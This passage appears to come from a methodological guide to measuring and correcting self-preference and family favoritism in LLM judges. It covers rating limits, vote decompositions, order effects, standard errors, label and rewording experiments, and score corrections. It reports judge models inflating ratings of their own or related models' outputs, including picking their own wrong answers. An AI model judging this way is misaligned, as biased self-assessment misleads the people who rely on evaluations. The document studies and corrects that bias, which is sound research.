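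A further difficulty in studies of favoritism is that family membership belongs to the model, not to the individual response, and the 1,000 responses in the example come from only ten models. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) handles such data by averaging within each cluster, here each candidate model, and basing the analysis on how much of the variation between those averages a missing attribute could explain. With only ten models, the five relatives could easily share a habit, such as opening with a summary, that the five rivals lack. Testing more models makes such a coincidence less likely, but asking the same ten models more questions does not.

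## Rating limits, votes, overlap and uncertainty

An analyst who has measured every relevant attribute can still get the residual wrong. Scores cannot go beyond the ends of the scale, votes need a different regression from ratings, and some responses have no counterpart in the other group. A benchmark may also contain too few questions or models for a precise estimate.

### Ceilings and floors

A ten-point scale caps scores at 10. In the invented example below, a reference judge from outside the family would give the related response 10.5 points if the scale allowed it. The judge under test has the same preferences but is one point harsher.

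| | Related response | Unrelated response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judge, without a limit | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Reference judge, actual scores | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Harsher judge, actual scores | 9.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

The double difference is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the harsher judge seems to favor its family by half a point even though it has no such bias. A judge one point more lenient than the reference judge would give 10 and 9, for a double difference of 1 − 2 = −1, which looks like bias against its own family. Severity normally cancels in a double difference, but here the rating limit removes part of its effect on only one of the two responses.

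Judges often differ in severity by this much. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, although all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). That gap is equivalent to about two points on a scale from 1 to 10.

The bottom of the scale causes similar trouble. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models encourage users to treat them as companions, subtracts scores in control conditions from scores in treatment conditions. One of its two judges rarely gave a zero, which raised the mean control score from 0.289 to 1.207. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but disagreed on the sign of 7 of 24 effects.

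A ceiling can also distort the decomposition of one judge's scores. If a judge adds a point to every related response, a response worth 7 gets 8, but a response worth 9.8 gets only 10. The bonus shrinks as quality rises, which lowers the related coefficients and could produce a pattern like the one in the running example, where favor fell as quality rose. Before interpreting the interaction, an analyst should check what share of each group's scores lie at the top and bottom of the scale. A group with a mean of 8 may still include many 10s, so checking the mean is not enough.

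Ranks can also understate self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Opus wrote the best answers overall but raised its own by only 0.97 positions. The paper takes this as a sign that self-preference depends on the judge and not on the quality of its answers. However, an answer that other judges already rank near the top has little room to rise, so Opus's figure may be too low.

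### Models for bounded ratings

A Tobit model treats a score of 10 as "10 or more" and a score of 1 as "1 or less". It assumes that each rating reflects an underlying score with no limits and normally distributed errors, and estimates how attributes affect it. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalized AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks, compared Tobit with ordinary regression. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The paper found no evidence that effects were hidden by a ceiling in its first study. An analyst of judges can run the same comparison, and if the two models give similar estimates, the limits probably matter little.

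Tobit assumes that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as that from 9 to 10, which may be wrong for a judge that gives mostly 8s and 9s. Ordered logistic regression assumes only that a higher score is better and estimates the cut points between scores from the data. It is usually the better choice when a judge uses only a few scores.

Sunkavalli used a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each judge its own severity:

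log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − s_j − d − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the essay, s_j is the severity of judge j, d is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. An analyst could add a term for related responses. Severity shifts the odds of a higher score instead of subtracting a fixed number of points, so a judge that gives many 10s does not automatically appear to have different preferences from a harsher judge.

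The coefficients of these models are not in points, but their predictions can be converted to points. An ordered regression fitted to the unrelated responses gives the probability of each score for every related response. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives that response's expected score. The average of these expected scores is the counterfactual mean, which cannot exceed 10.

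The analyst can also check where on the scale a gap arises. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) measures effects as changes in the probability of a given category, or of that category and all higher ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the mean equals 1 plus the share of responses scoring at least 2, the share scoring at least 3, and so on up to 10. If most of a 0.8-point gap comes from the share scoring 10, the judge is mainly separating excellent responses from good ones. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) offers an estimator for survey answers that an analyst could adapt to a judge's ratings.

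Even when no scores reach a limit, the size of a double difference depends on its units. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on an easy benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The double difference was positive whether measured in percentage points, in log-odds or as the share of errors removed. But the share of the benchmark improvement that did not carry over to the real data was 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in errors removed, so an analyst should choose the units before seeing the results.

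### Decomposing votes

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the judge accepts a response, ordinary regression can predict impossible rates, such as 104%. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025) recommends logistic regression for double differences of yes/no outcomes and of shares.

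The decomposition keeps the same steps, but to get the counterfactual acceptance rate, the analyst has to predict a probability for each related response and average the predictions. Putting the group's mean attributes into the equation no longer works because the model is nonlinear. For example, two responses with log-odds of 0 and 4 have probabilities of 50% and 98%, which average 74%, but their average log-odds of 2 corresponds to 88%.

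Dividing the explained part among attributes takes another step, because each attribute's effect on the probability depends on the others. The economist Robert Fairlie developed one method for doing this. Applied to a judge, it pairs related and unrelated responses with similar ranks in predicted probability, swaps their attributes one at a time, and records how the average prediction changes. The result depends on the order of the swaps, so analysts usually average over many random orders.

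Yun's method is quicker. It multiplies each coefficient by the difference in that attribute's mean, then divides the explained part among the attributes in proportion to these products. If quality contributes 0.4 to the log-odds and length contributes 0.3, and together they explain 14 percentage points, the method attributes 8 points to quality and 6 to length.

Pairwise comparisons need a different design because a win for one response is a loss for the other, so pairs of one related and one unrelated response cannot supply a separate equation for each group. The analyst can fit one equation to pairs of unrelated responses, using the differences in their attributes, and then use it to predict how often related responses should beat unrelated ones. If the prediction is 58% and the actual rate is 65%, attributes explain 8 of the 15 points above an even split, and the other 7 are the residual.

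Logistic coefficients have another peculiarity, which the next example shows. A judge accepts or rejects answers to easy and hard questions, and half of each group's answers are to easy questions. Difficulty is not a confounder, because both groups face the same mix.

| | Unrelated accepted | Related accepted | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 4.00 |
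| Hard questions | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| All questions | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.45 |

The difference in acceptance rates is 30 points in every row. But the coefficient for related responses, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, rises from 1.24 to 1.39 when the regression includes difficulty, so adding this control seems to reveal more favoritism. This effect, called non-collapsibility, arises because averaging probabilities and then taking the odds is not the same as averaging the odds.

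Non-collapsibility can explain why the same-family coefficient in *Who Judges Matters* rose slightly when the researchers added controls. It is safer to compare regressions by their predicted probabilities. Near an even split, one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 25 percentage points, so the paper's coefficient of 0.270 without controls corresponds to about 6.7 points, the same as the paper's average lift.

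Converting ratings into votes with a pass mark creates a different problem, because a small change in rating can change the vote only for responses near the mark. In Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, judges rated texts from 0 to 5 with and without a low score and accompanying notes from an earlier evaluation in the prompt. Including them lowered Llama 3.2 3B's ratings by 0.254 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.233. With a pass mark of 4, Llama's acceptance rate fell by 3.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 8.9. A model family whose responses cluster just below the pass mark could gain far more votes from a small rating bonus than one whose responses are clearly good or bad.

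### Order effects

Many judges prefer whichever response they read first. In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges chose different winners for 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, and Gemma did so for 78.8%. Indecision alone cannot explain these rates, because a judge that chose a particular response with probability p each time, regardless of order, would choose different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

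The first response won 77.8% of all verdicts. It would have won 77.7% if the judges had picked the first response both times in every reversed pair (55.4% of pairs) and once in each remaining pair (44.6%). Nearly all reversals must therefore have favored the first position.

Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of going first, but it also scores a pair as a tie whenever the judge's choice reverses with the order, even if the judge slightly prefers one response. Gemma gave its own family an average support of 0.543. If it reversed as often on pairs involving its own family as on others, only 21.2% of those pairs could move its support away from 0.5, and it must have chosen its own family in about 70% of that 21.2%. A judge with the same preferences but less sensitivity to order would show a larger lift.

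Leaving out the reversed pairs would raise the estimate, probably to more than twice the average lift of 0.067, but it would not be a fair estimate for all pairs. A judge tends to give the same verdict in both orders when one response is clearly better or when its preference is strong, so the remaining pairs would be those with the strongest preferences. Each judge would also keep a different set of pairs, so the column comparison would no longer be based on the same responses, and differences in quality could confound it again.

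The lift over all pairs is therefore the better main result, and the reversal rate should be reported beside it. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders recovers some of the lost information. Panickssery and colleagues did this with summaries. If a judge gives its own response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability of 0.6 still shows a preference for its own response.

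Repeating the same prompt will not reveal a judge's position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers about 541,000 judgments and includes models from April 2026, found two commercially used judges with severe position bias. Both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they gave the same biased verdicts almost every time.

### Responses without a counterpart

The counterfactual mean relies on extrapolation when related responses have attributes that no unrelated response has.

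Suppose a fifth of the related responses in the running example are 900 words long, while no unrelated response exceeds 500. The unrelated equation adds 0.3 points per hundred words up to 900 words. If the judge stops rewarding length at 500 words, the prediction for each of these long responses is 1.2 points too high. The counterfactual mean is then 0.24 points too high, and the residual should be 0.34 instead of 0.1. None of the unrelated responses is long enough to test whether the reward stops.

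Hugo Ñopo's matching method, published in 2008 for wage gaps, separates responses that have a match in the other group from those that don't. The analyst sorts responses into cells by attributes such as quality band, length band and format. Cells that contain both related and unrelated responses form the common support. Across those cells, the analyst reweights the unrelated responses to match the mix of attributes among the related ones.

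In an invented example of the 0.8-point gap, 80% of related responses have a match and average 7.4, and the other 20% average 8.4. Among unrelated responses, 90% have a match and average 6.9, and the other 10% average 5.9. Reweighting raises the average of the matched unrelated responses to 7.2.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, matched responses | 7.2 − 6.9 | 0.3 |
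| Residual, matched responses | 7.4 − 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Related responses without a match | 0.2 × (8.4 − 7.4) | 0.2 |
| Unrelated responses without a match | 0.1 × (6.9 − 5.9) | 0.1 |
| Gap | | 0.8 |

Only the first two parts compare similar responses. The last two could reflect better responses, favoritism or both. Matching also needs many responses, because each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Five quality bands, five length bands and three formats already make 75 cells.

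Double machine learning handles more attributes. It estimates two things with flexible models: μ(X), the score the judge would give an unrelated response with attributes X, and e(X), the probability that a response with those attributes is related. The models learn from one part of the data and make predictions for the rest, so no response influences its own prediction. With the unrelated valuation as the reference, the formula that Flachaire and Picard give for the unexplained part can be written as

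residual = (1 / n_R) × [sum over related responses of (Y − μ(X)) − sum over unrelated responses of e(X) / (1 − e(X)) × (Y − μ(X))]

Y is the judge's actual score and n_R is the number of related responses. The first sum compares the actual scores of related responses with their predicted scores. The second corrects for errors in those predictions, giving more weight to unrelated responses that resemble related ones. The estimate is accurate in large samples if either the model that predicts scores or the model that sets the weights is correct.

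The method still needs overlap. An unrelated response with e = 0.5 has a weight of 1, but one with e = 0.99 has a weight of 99, so a few unusual responses can determine the result. Flexible models make this more likely because they separate the groups better. Flachaire and Picard show that Neumark's reference avoids both the extreme weights and the extrapolation by multiplying the favor toward each related response by 1 − e. A response with e = 0.99 then hardly counts, so the residual barely reflects how the judge treats the family's most distinctive responses.

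An analyst can plot e for both groups before choosing a method. If many related responses have values near 1, the residual for the common support is more trustworthy than the residual for all responses, and the report should give the share of responses left out. If a phrase appears in every related response and in no unrelated one, there is no common support, and only an experiment that adds or removes the phrase could show how it affects the judge's decisions.

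### Standard errors

Responses to the same prompt are not independent, but ordinary standard errors treat them as if they were. Suppose ten models, five of them related to the judge, each answer 100 prompts, and individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| What else varies between prompts (standard deviation of 1 point) | Ordinary standard error of the gap | Correct standard error |
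|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, equally for both groups | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| The judge's favor toward its family | 0.077 | 0.118 |

Both groups of models answer every prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel, which makes the ordinary standard error too large. Prompts also differ in how much the judge favors related models. Because these differences do not cancel, they make the ordinary standard error too small. Clustering by prompt accounts for both effects by allowing the errors of responses to the same prompt to be correlated.

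More calls to the judge do not replace more prompts. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid ratings of only 20 texts. The earlier score lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings by 0.706 points, and resampling the texts gave a 95% confidence interval from −1.139 to −0.245. Treating the roughly 16,000 calls behind this estimate as independent would have given an interval of only about ±0.05 points around it.

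The bootstrap provides confidence intervals for a whole decomposition:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeping all the responses to each prompt together.
2. Repeat every step of the analysis on the new sample, including any correction for noise in the quality score, both regressions and the choice of matched responses.
3. Save the gap, the explained part and the residual at both valuations.
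4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of each saved figure as its confidence interval.

Repeating only the last calculation would leave out the uncertainty in the coefficients. *Who Judges Matters* drew 2,000 samples of prompts to compute the interval around its average lift, and Sunkavalli drew 1,000 samples of essays for judge severity.

Resampling prompts shows how much the result might change with other prompts, but not with other models. Chae and colleagues found no significant average self-preference once they let favor vary between judges, because the standard errors grew while the estimates stayed the same.

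For a single judge, the analyst can test the residual by relabeling the candidates. With five related models and five rivals, there are 252 ways to choose which five to call related. The analyst calculates the residual for each choice and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. If the real residual is the largest, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. If the judge is the only related model and there are eight rivals, there are only nine choices, so the p-value cannot be below 1/9, or 0.11, however many prompts the models answer. Such a study can show that the judge scores its own responses unusually high on this benchmark, but it cannot rule out that one model in nine would stand out as much by chance.

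Percentages are unstable when the gap is small. If attributes explain 0.4 points and the residual is −0.3, the gap is 0.1 and the explained share is 400%. If another sample of prompts left the explained part at 0.4 but changed the residual to −0.45, the gap would be −0.05 and the share −800%. An analyst should report both parts in points, with confidence intervals, and add a percentage only when the interval for the gap is well away from zero.

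## Testing the residual by experiment and correcting scores

Statistical controls can rule out only the attributes an analyst thinks to measure. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing, such as the name of a response's author, and leaving everything else the same.

Research on peer review shows that a residual can be misleading. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences, using a statistical detector to find text written with AI help. At one conference, ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than human ones, and the increase was 0.376 points larger for AI-assisted papers, even after adjusting for subject area. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced this apparent favoritism to 0.096 points, with only weak evidence that it differed from zero.

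AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. This is the (β_j − β_k)(X_R − X_U) term of the double difference. A reviewer who gives less weight to quality will seem to favor any group whose papers are below average. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers with no human involved, and it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7. Its extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers was 0.625 points across ICLR 2025 submissions but −0.038 among accepted papers, few of which were weak.

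With AI judges, researchers have changed the author label, compared different authors' responses of equal quality, and changed the wording.

### Changing only the label

Chae and colleagues tested both blind and labeled judging by having ten judges rate sets of prewritten story ingredients. The models only chose the ingredients, so the sets had no prose style.

In the blind test, seven judges rated their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap at 1.09 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.86. Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 0.51. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi's gap is weak evidence of favoritism.

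Excluding two judges that barely distinguished good sets from bad ones, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, reduced the adjusted average of 0.181 points almost to zero. Their raw gaps were only 0.04 and −0.08, so they probably raised the adjusted average this much because other judges rated their sets below average. A judge that barely separates good from bad won't score its own weak sets much lower, and the adjustment counts the absence of a lower score as favoritism.

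Leaving out those two judges is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the others are neutral. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let favoritism vary between them, the 95% confidence interval for average favoritism ran from −0.08 to 0.44.

The label experiment used 40 pairs per judge. Each pair had one set by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had rated the two almost equally when the sources were hidden. The judge then saw each set twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. None named a model, so a model's reputation could not affect the ratings.

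| True author | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

Judges rated a set about 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when it was labeled as their own, whoever had made it, and all ten judges showed this effect. Compared with their ratings of unlabeled sets, six judges rated sets labeled as their own higher and the other labeled sets lower. Claude Opus 4.7 rated sets labeled as its own 0.275 points higher and the others almost the same, while GPT-5.5 rated sets labeled as its own the same and the others 0.340 points lower.

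The true author made almost no difference, but this isn't further evidence of neutrality, because the researchers had picked pairs that each judge already rated equally. If a judge had inflated the scores of its own sets by half a point, the matching would have paired them with sets that were half a point better.

Showing a judge the authors' names, or asking it to grade "your previous answer", can therefore create favoritism that a blind test of the same judge would miss. A residual estimated from blind scores may be too small for an evaluation that includes these cues. Analysts should hide the labels and remove any sentence where a response identifies the model that wrote it, since that could also act as a label.

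The blind result is harder to generalize than the label result. An essay or a program gives a judge many more signs of its author than a list of prewritten sentences does, so a judge that is neutral about such lists may still favor its own prose. Chae and colleagues also didn't check their scoring criteria against human ratings.

A repeat of the label experiment used 90 research proposals, which the ten models wrote and Claude Haiku 4.5 put into a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall rating by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the ingredient sets. It raised novelty ratings by 0.244 but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.116, so it didn't raise every rating. Neither experiment used questions with checkable answers, where a label might matter less.

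### Comparing responses of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then judged its own responses against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

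The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own response in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they took equal pairs written by other models, designated one response in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge picked it in both orders. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

| Judge | Picks its own response | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
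| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight judges significantly favored their own responses, nine disfavored them, and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own responses the most, but Pombal and colleagues found it lenient toward its own failed code, so a judge's bias on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

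The baseline can't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. If each response in a pair takes a turn as the target, only one of them can win in both orders, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It therefore corrects only for indecision and position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response and writes the longest ones itself. It would pick its own response every time, against a baseline of 0.5, so its measured self-preference would be 0.5, even though it would pick any other model's response if that were longest. The measure therefore combines taste and residual, with merit held close to zero.

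The quality match is also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, more than twice the threshold for counting two responses as equal. On 1,000 responses chosen to be hard to separate, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the automatic decisions about which pairs were equal. As in a regression, this noise makes strong models look biased toward themselves, but it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong model, disfavored itself.

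Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Gemma 3 judges all come from Google. If Gemini overrated Gemma's responses, the supposedly equal pairs would contain slightly worse responses from Gemma, so the measured self-preference of the Gemma judges is more likely to be too low than too high. The paper's results by type of task are less reliable. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking's reported self-preference is between 0.336 and 0.540 on the three types that make up 86% of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its overall figure of 0.124.

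### Changing the wording

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether disguising a response's author reduces self-preference. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. Mahbub and Feng took pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the nine judges chose the rival's correct answer.

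| Judge | Original wording | Two words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The edits do not seem to have reduced self-preference by making the answers worse. They changed the preferences of judges outside the pair much less, and human annotators who compared 500 edited answers with the originals saw no difference in quality. Wording therefore affects self-preference, but changing two words removes only a little of it. GPT-OSS 20B still chose its own wrong answer in 69% of cases. Reduced self-recognition may not fully explain the improvement, because Mistral Small improved most although its accuracy at identifying its own answers fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%.

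Next, the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They concluded that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it judges correct. Any model that gave the same answer would benefit, so this would not be favoritism toward an author. The judge may also have weakened arguments for answers it judged wrong while rewriting them, and the human check covered only the synonym edits, not these rewrites.

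Style still affected some judges' choices when it conflicted with belief. In another test, the researchers swapped the reasons, so that the rival's correct answer came with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose that answer, although they had originally given a different one.

An analyst can test a residual in a similar way by having an outside model reword all the responses, from both related and unrelated models, and then repeating the decomposition. The rewording covers both groups because the judge might like or dislike the outside model's style. If the residual shrinks while the quality scores stay the same, some of the original residual came from wording.

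### Subtracting the estimated bias

*Play Favorites* recommends estimating a judge's self-preference and family preference against human ratings, then subtracting them from its scores. The amount subtracted depends on which attributes the regression includes. In the running example, the family's lead of 0.8 points consists of 0.4 for merit, 0.3 for taste and a residual of 0.1, if quality counts as merit and length as taste. The table assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated within each group.

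| Attributes in the regression | Points subtracted | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and length | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Quality only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quality only, with a reliability of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first correction removes the residual and keeps the judge's preference for length. The second removes both and leaves exactly the merit part. In the third, noise in the quality score keeps it from capturing half of the family's real advantage, so the correction also removes that half.

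Subtracting the same number from every response also leaves errors when the favor varies between responses. The judge in the running example gives a weak, short response from its family 0.9 points too many and a strong, long one 0.4 too few. Subtracting 0.1 from both leaves the weak response 0.8 points too high and the strong one 0.5 too low. It is better to use the two regressions to predict the favor for each response and subtract that prediction.

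*Play Favorites* also suggests prediction-powered inference, which needs only a limited number of human ratings. People rate random samples of related and unrelated responses. For each group, the analyst calculates the average difference between the human ratings and the judge's scores, then adjusts the judge's mean for the whole group by that amount. In the running example, people would rate the related sample about 0.6 points below the judge and the unrelated sample about 0.3 below. The corrected means are then 7.0 and 6.5, so the related responses lead by 0.5 points of quality, which is worth 0.4 of the judge's points.

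Random errors in the human ratings average out here instead of weakening a coefficient, so they don't remove credit that a model earned. But the method treats every systematic difference between the judge and the raters as the judge's mistake. If the judge detects errors that people miss, the correction discards that information.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to a judge's probabilities. A judge is calibrated if responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time, and multicalibration requires this within many groups at once. Family bias then appears as overconfidence in responses from the judge's own family. The method can also correct errors in groups that nobody has specified, if the available data about the responses reveal the pattern. In tests on pairwise comparisons, it improved both the judge's predictions and its calibration.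 It reduces taste and residual together, but only relative to the verdicts used as the standard, so if those come from people who like long answers, the corrected judge will favor long answers too.

### Pulling judges toward a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects judges' scores without human ratings. Ten models compared pairs of one another's responses, and each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model. In the Elo system, an unexpected win raises a rating more than an expected one. A small neural network adjusts the size of each rating change and replaces the all-or-nothing verdict with a probability. It takes into account how similar the two responses are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the prompt. Training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average across all ten judges.

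The researchers tested the trained network on 100 new prompts.

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |

Before the correction, the judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating they received from the others. Afterward, the range was from 15% below to 4% above. Agreement between judges is a poor test of a correction, though. When the network had no information about the judge's own answer (last row of the table), the corrected scores agreed even more with each other but matched human ratings less well than the uncorrected scores did.

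A plain average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, higher than UDA's 0.812. Averaging is therefore probably the better choice for anyone who can run all ten judges. A trained network could be more useful for correcting a single judge.

Moving a judge's scores toward a consensus reduces the residual and any taste peculiar to that judge. It keeps tastes that most judges share and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, may reinforce them. It can also remove earned credit when the judge is better than the rest. If the judge in the running example gives 0.8 points per point of quality but the others give only 0.4 because they miss subtle errors, fully matching them would cut the family's credit for quality from 0.4 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that well-calibrated judges may become slightly less accurate.

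### Judging one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions instead of its scores. Their prompt tells the judge to compare two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing a winner. The idea is that a familiar style will influence five specific comparisons less than one general impression.

Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, but the researchers tested only four judges, all of which strongly preferred their own responses. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

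The pairs were roughly equal in quality, so the reduction must have come from taste, residual or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. The paper also describes a majority vote across the five dimensions, but the published prompt asks only for a single letter based on overall quality, so it is unclear how the judges reached their verdicts.

A real majority vote could remove earned credit because it gives every dimension the same weight. A wrong answer could lose on accuracy but win narrowly on the other four dimensions, beating a correct answer 4 to 1. For factual questions, accuracy should count for more, or the judge should consider the other dimensions only when both answers are correct.

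### Balancing the panel

A panel with one judge from each family prevents any one family from supplying most of the votes. *Who Judges Matters* compared other panels with a balanced panel of four. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced result. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%.

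These figures measure how much the choice of judges matters, and favoritism is only one reason it does. Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on which response came first, and this probably accounts for much of its 58.3%. Removing any judge from a small panel can also change the results of close comparisons.

Balancing the panel cancels favoritism completely only if every judge favors its own family equally. In *Who Judges Matters*, the same-family lifts ranged from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma. If each judge's extra support for its own family comes equally from the other three, these lifts imply that the Gemma judge adds about 0.069 to Gemma's support and the Llama judge adds about 0.013 to Llama's. The balanced panel would then still put Gemma about 0.019 (nearly 2 percentage points) further ahead of Llama than four neutral judges would.

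Mahbub and Feng recommend leaving the model under evaluation off the panel. With four model families, an analyst could have each pair of responses judged only by the two families that wrote neither. This removes direct favoritism toward the two candidates, though the remaining judges may still favor one candidate's style. If the judges give ratings instead of votes, the analyst also has to adjust for how severe each judge is, because different judges will score different pairs.

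A panel averages its judges' tastes, which weakens an unusual preference but leaves a shared one in place. It also averages their competence. If only one of four judges can follow a difficult proof and the other three prefer a tidier proof with a mistake in it, the correct proof loses the vote. Excluding that one judge because it belongs to the same model family as a candidate would make the result even worse.

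### Checking for lost credit

A correction that reduces self-preference can also make a judge less accurate. When Mahbub and Feng also applied their synonym edits to pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct, six of the nine judges became more accurate overall. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.35 points, but DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.80. They report that an earlier method, which altered a judge's internal activations, reversed about half of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own response.

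Corrections for self-preference are riskiest when the judge is a strong model, because most of the wins it gives itself are deserved. Suppose exactly one response is correct in each of 1,000 pairs, and the judge wrote the correct one in 900. A correction that fixes 20 verdicts in the other 100 pairs lowers harmful self-preference by 20 percentage points. If it also makes 27 correct verdicts wrong among the 900, or 3%, the judge makes seven more mistakes overall. An analyst should therefore test a correction on questions with known answers and report how many undeserved and deserved wins it reverses.
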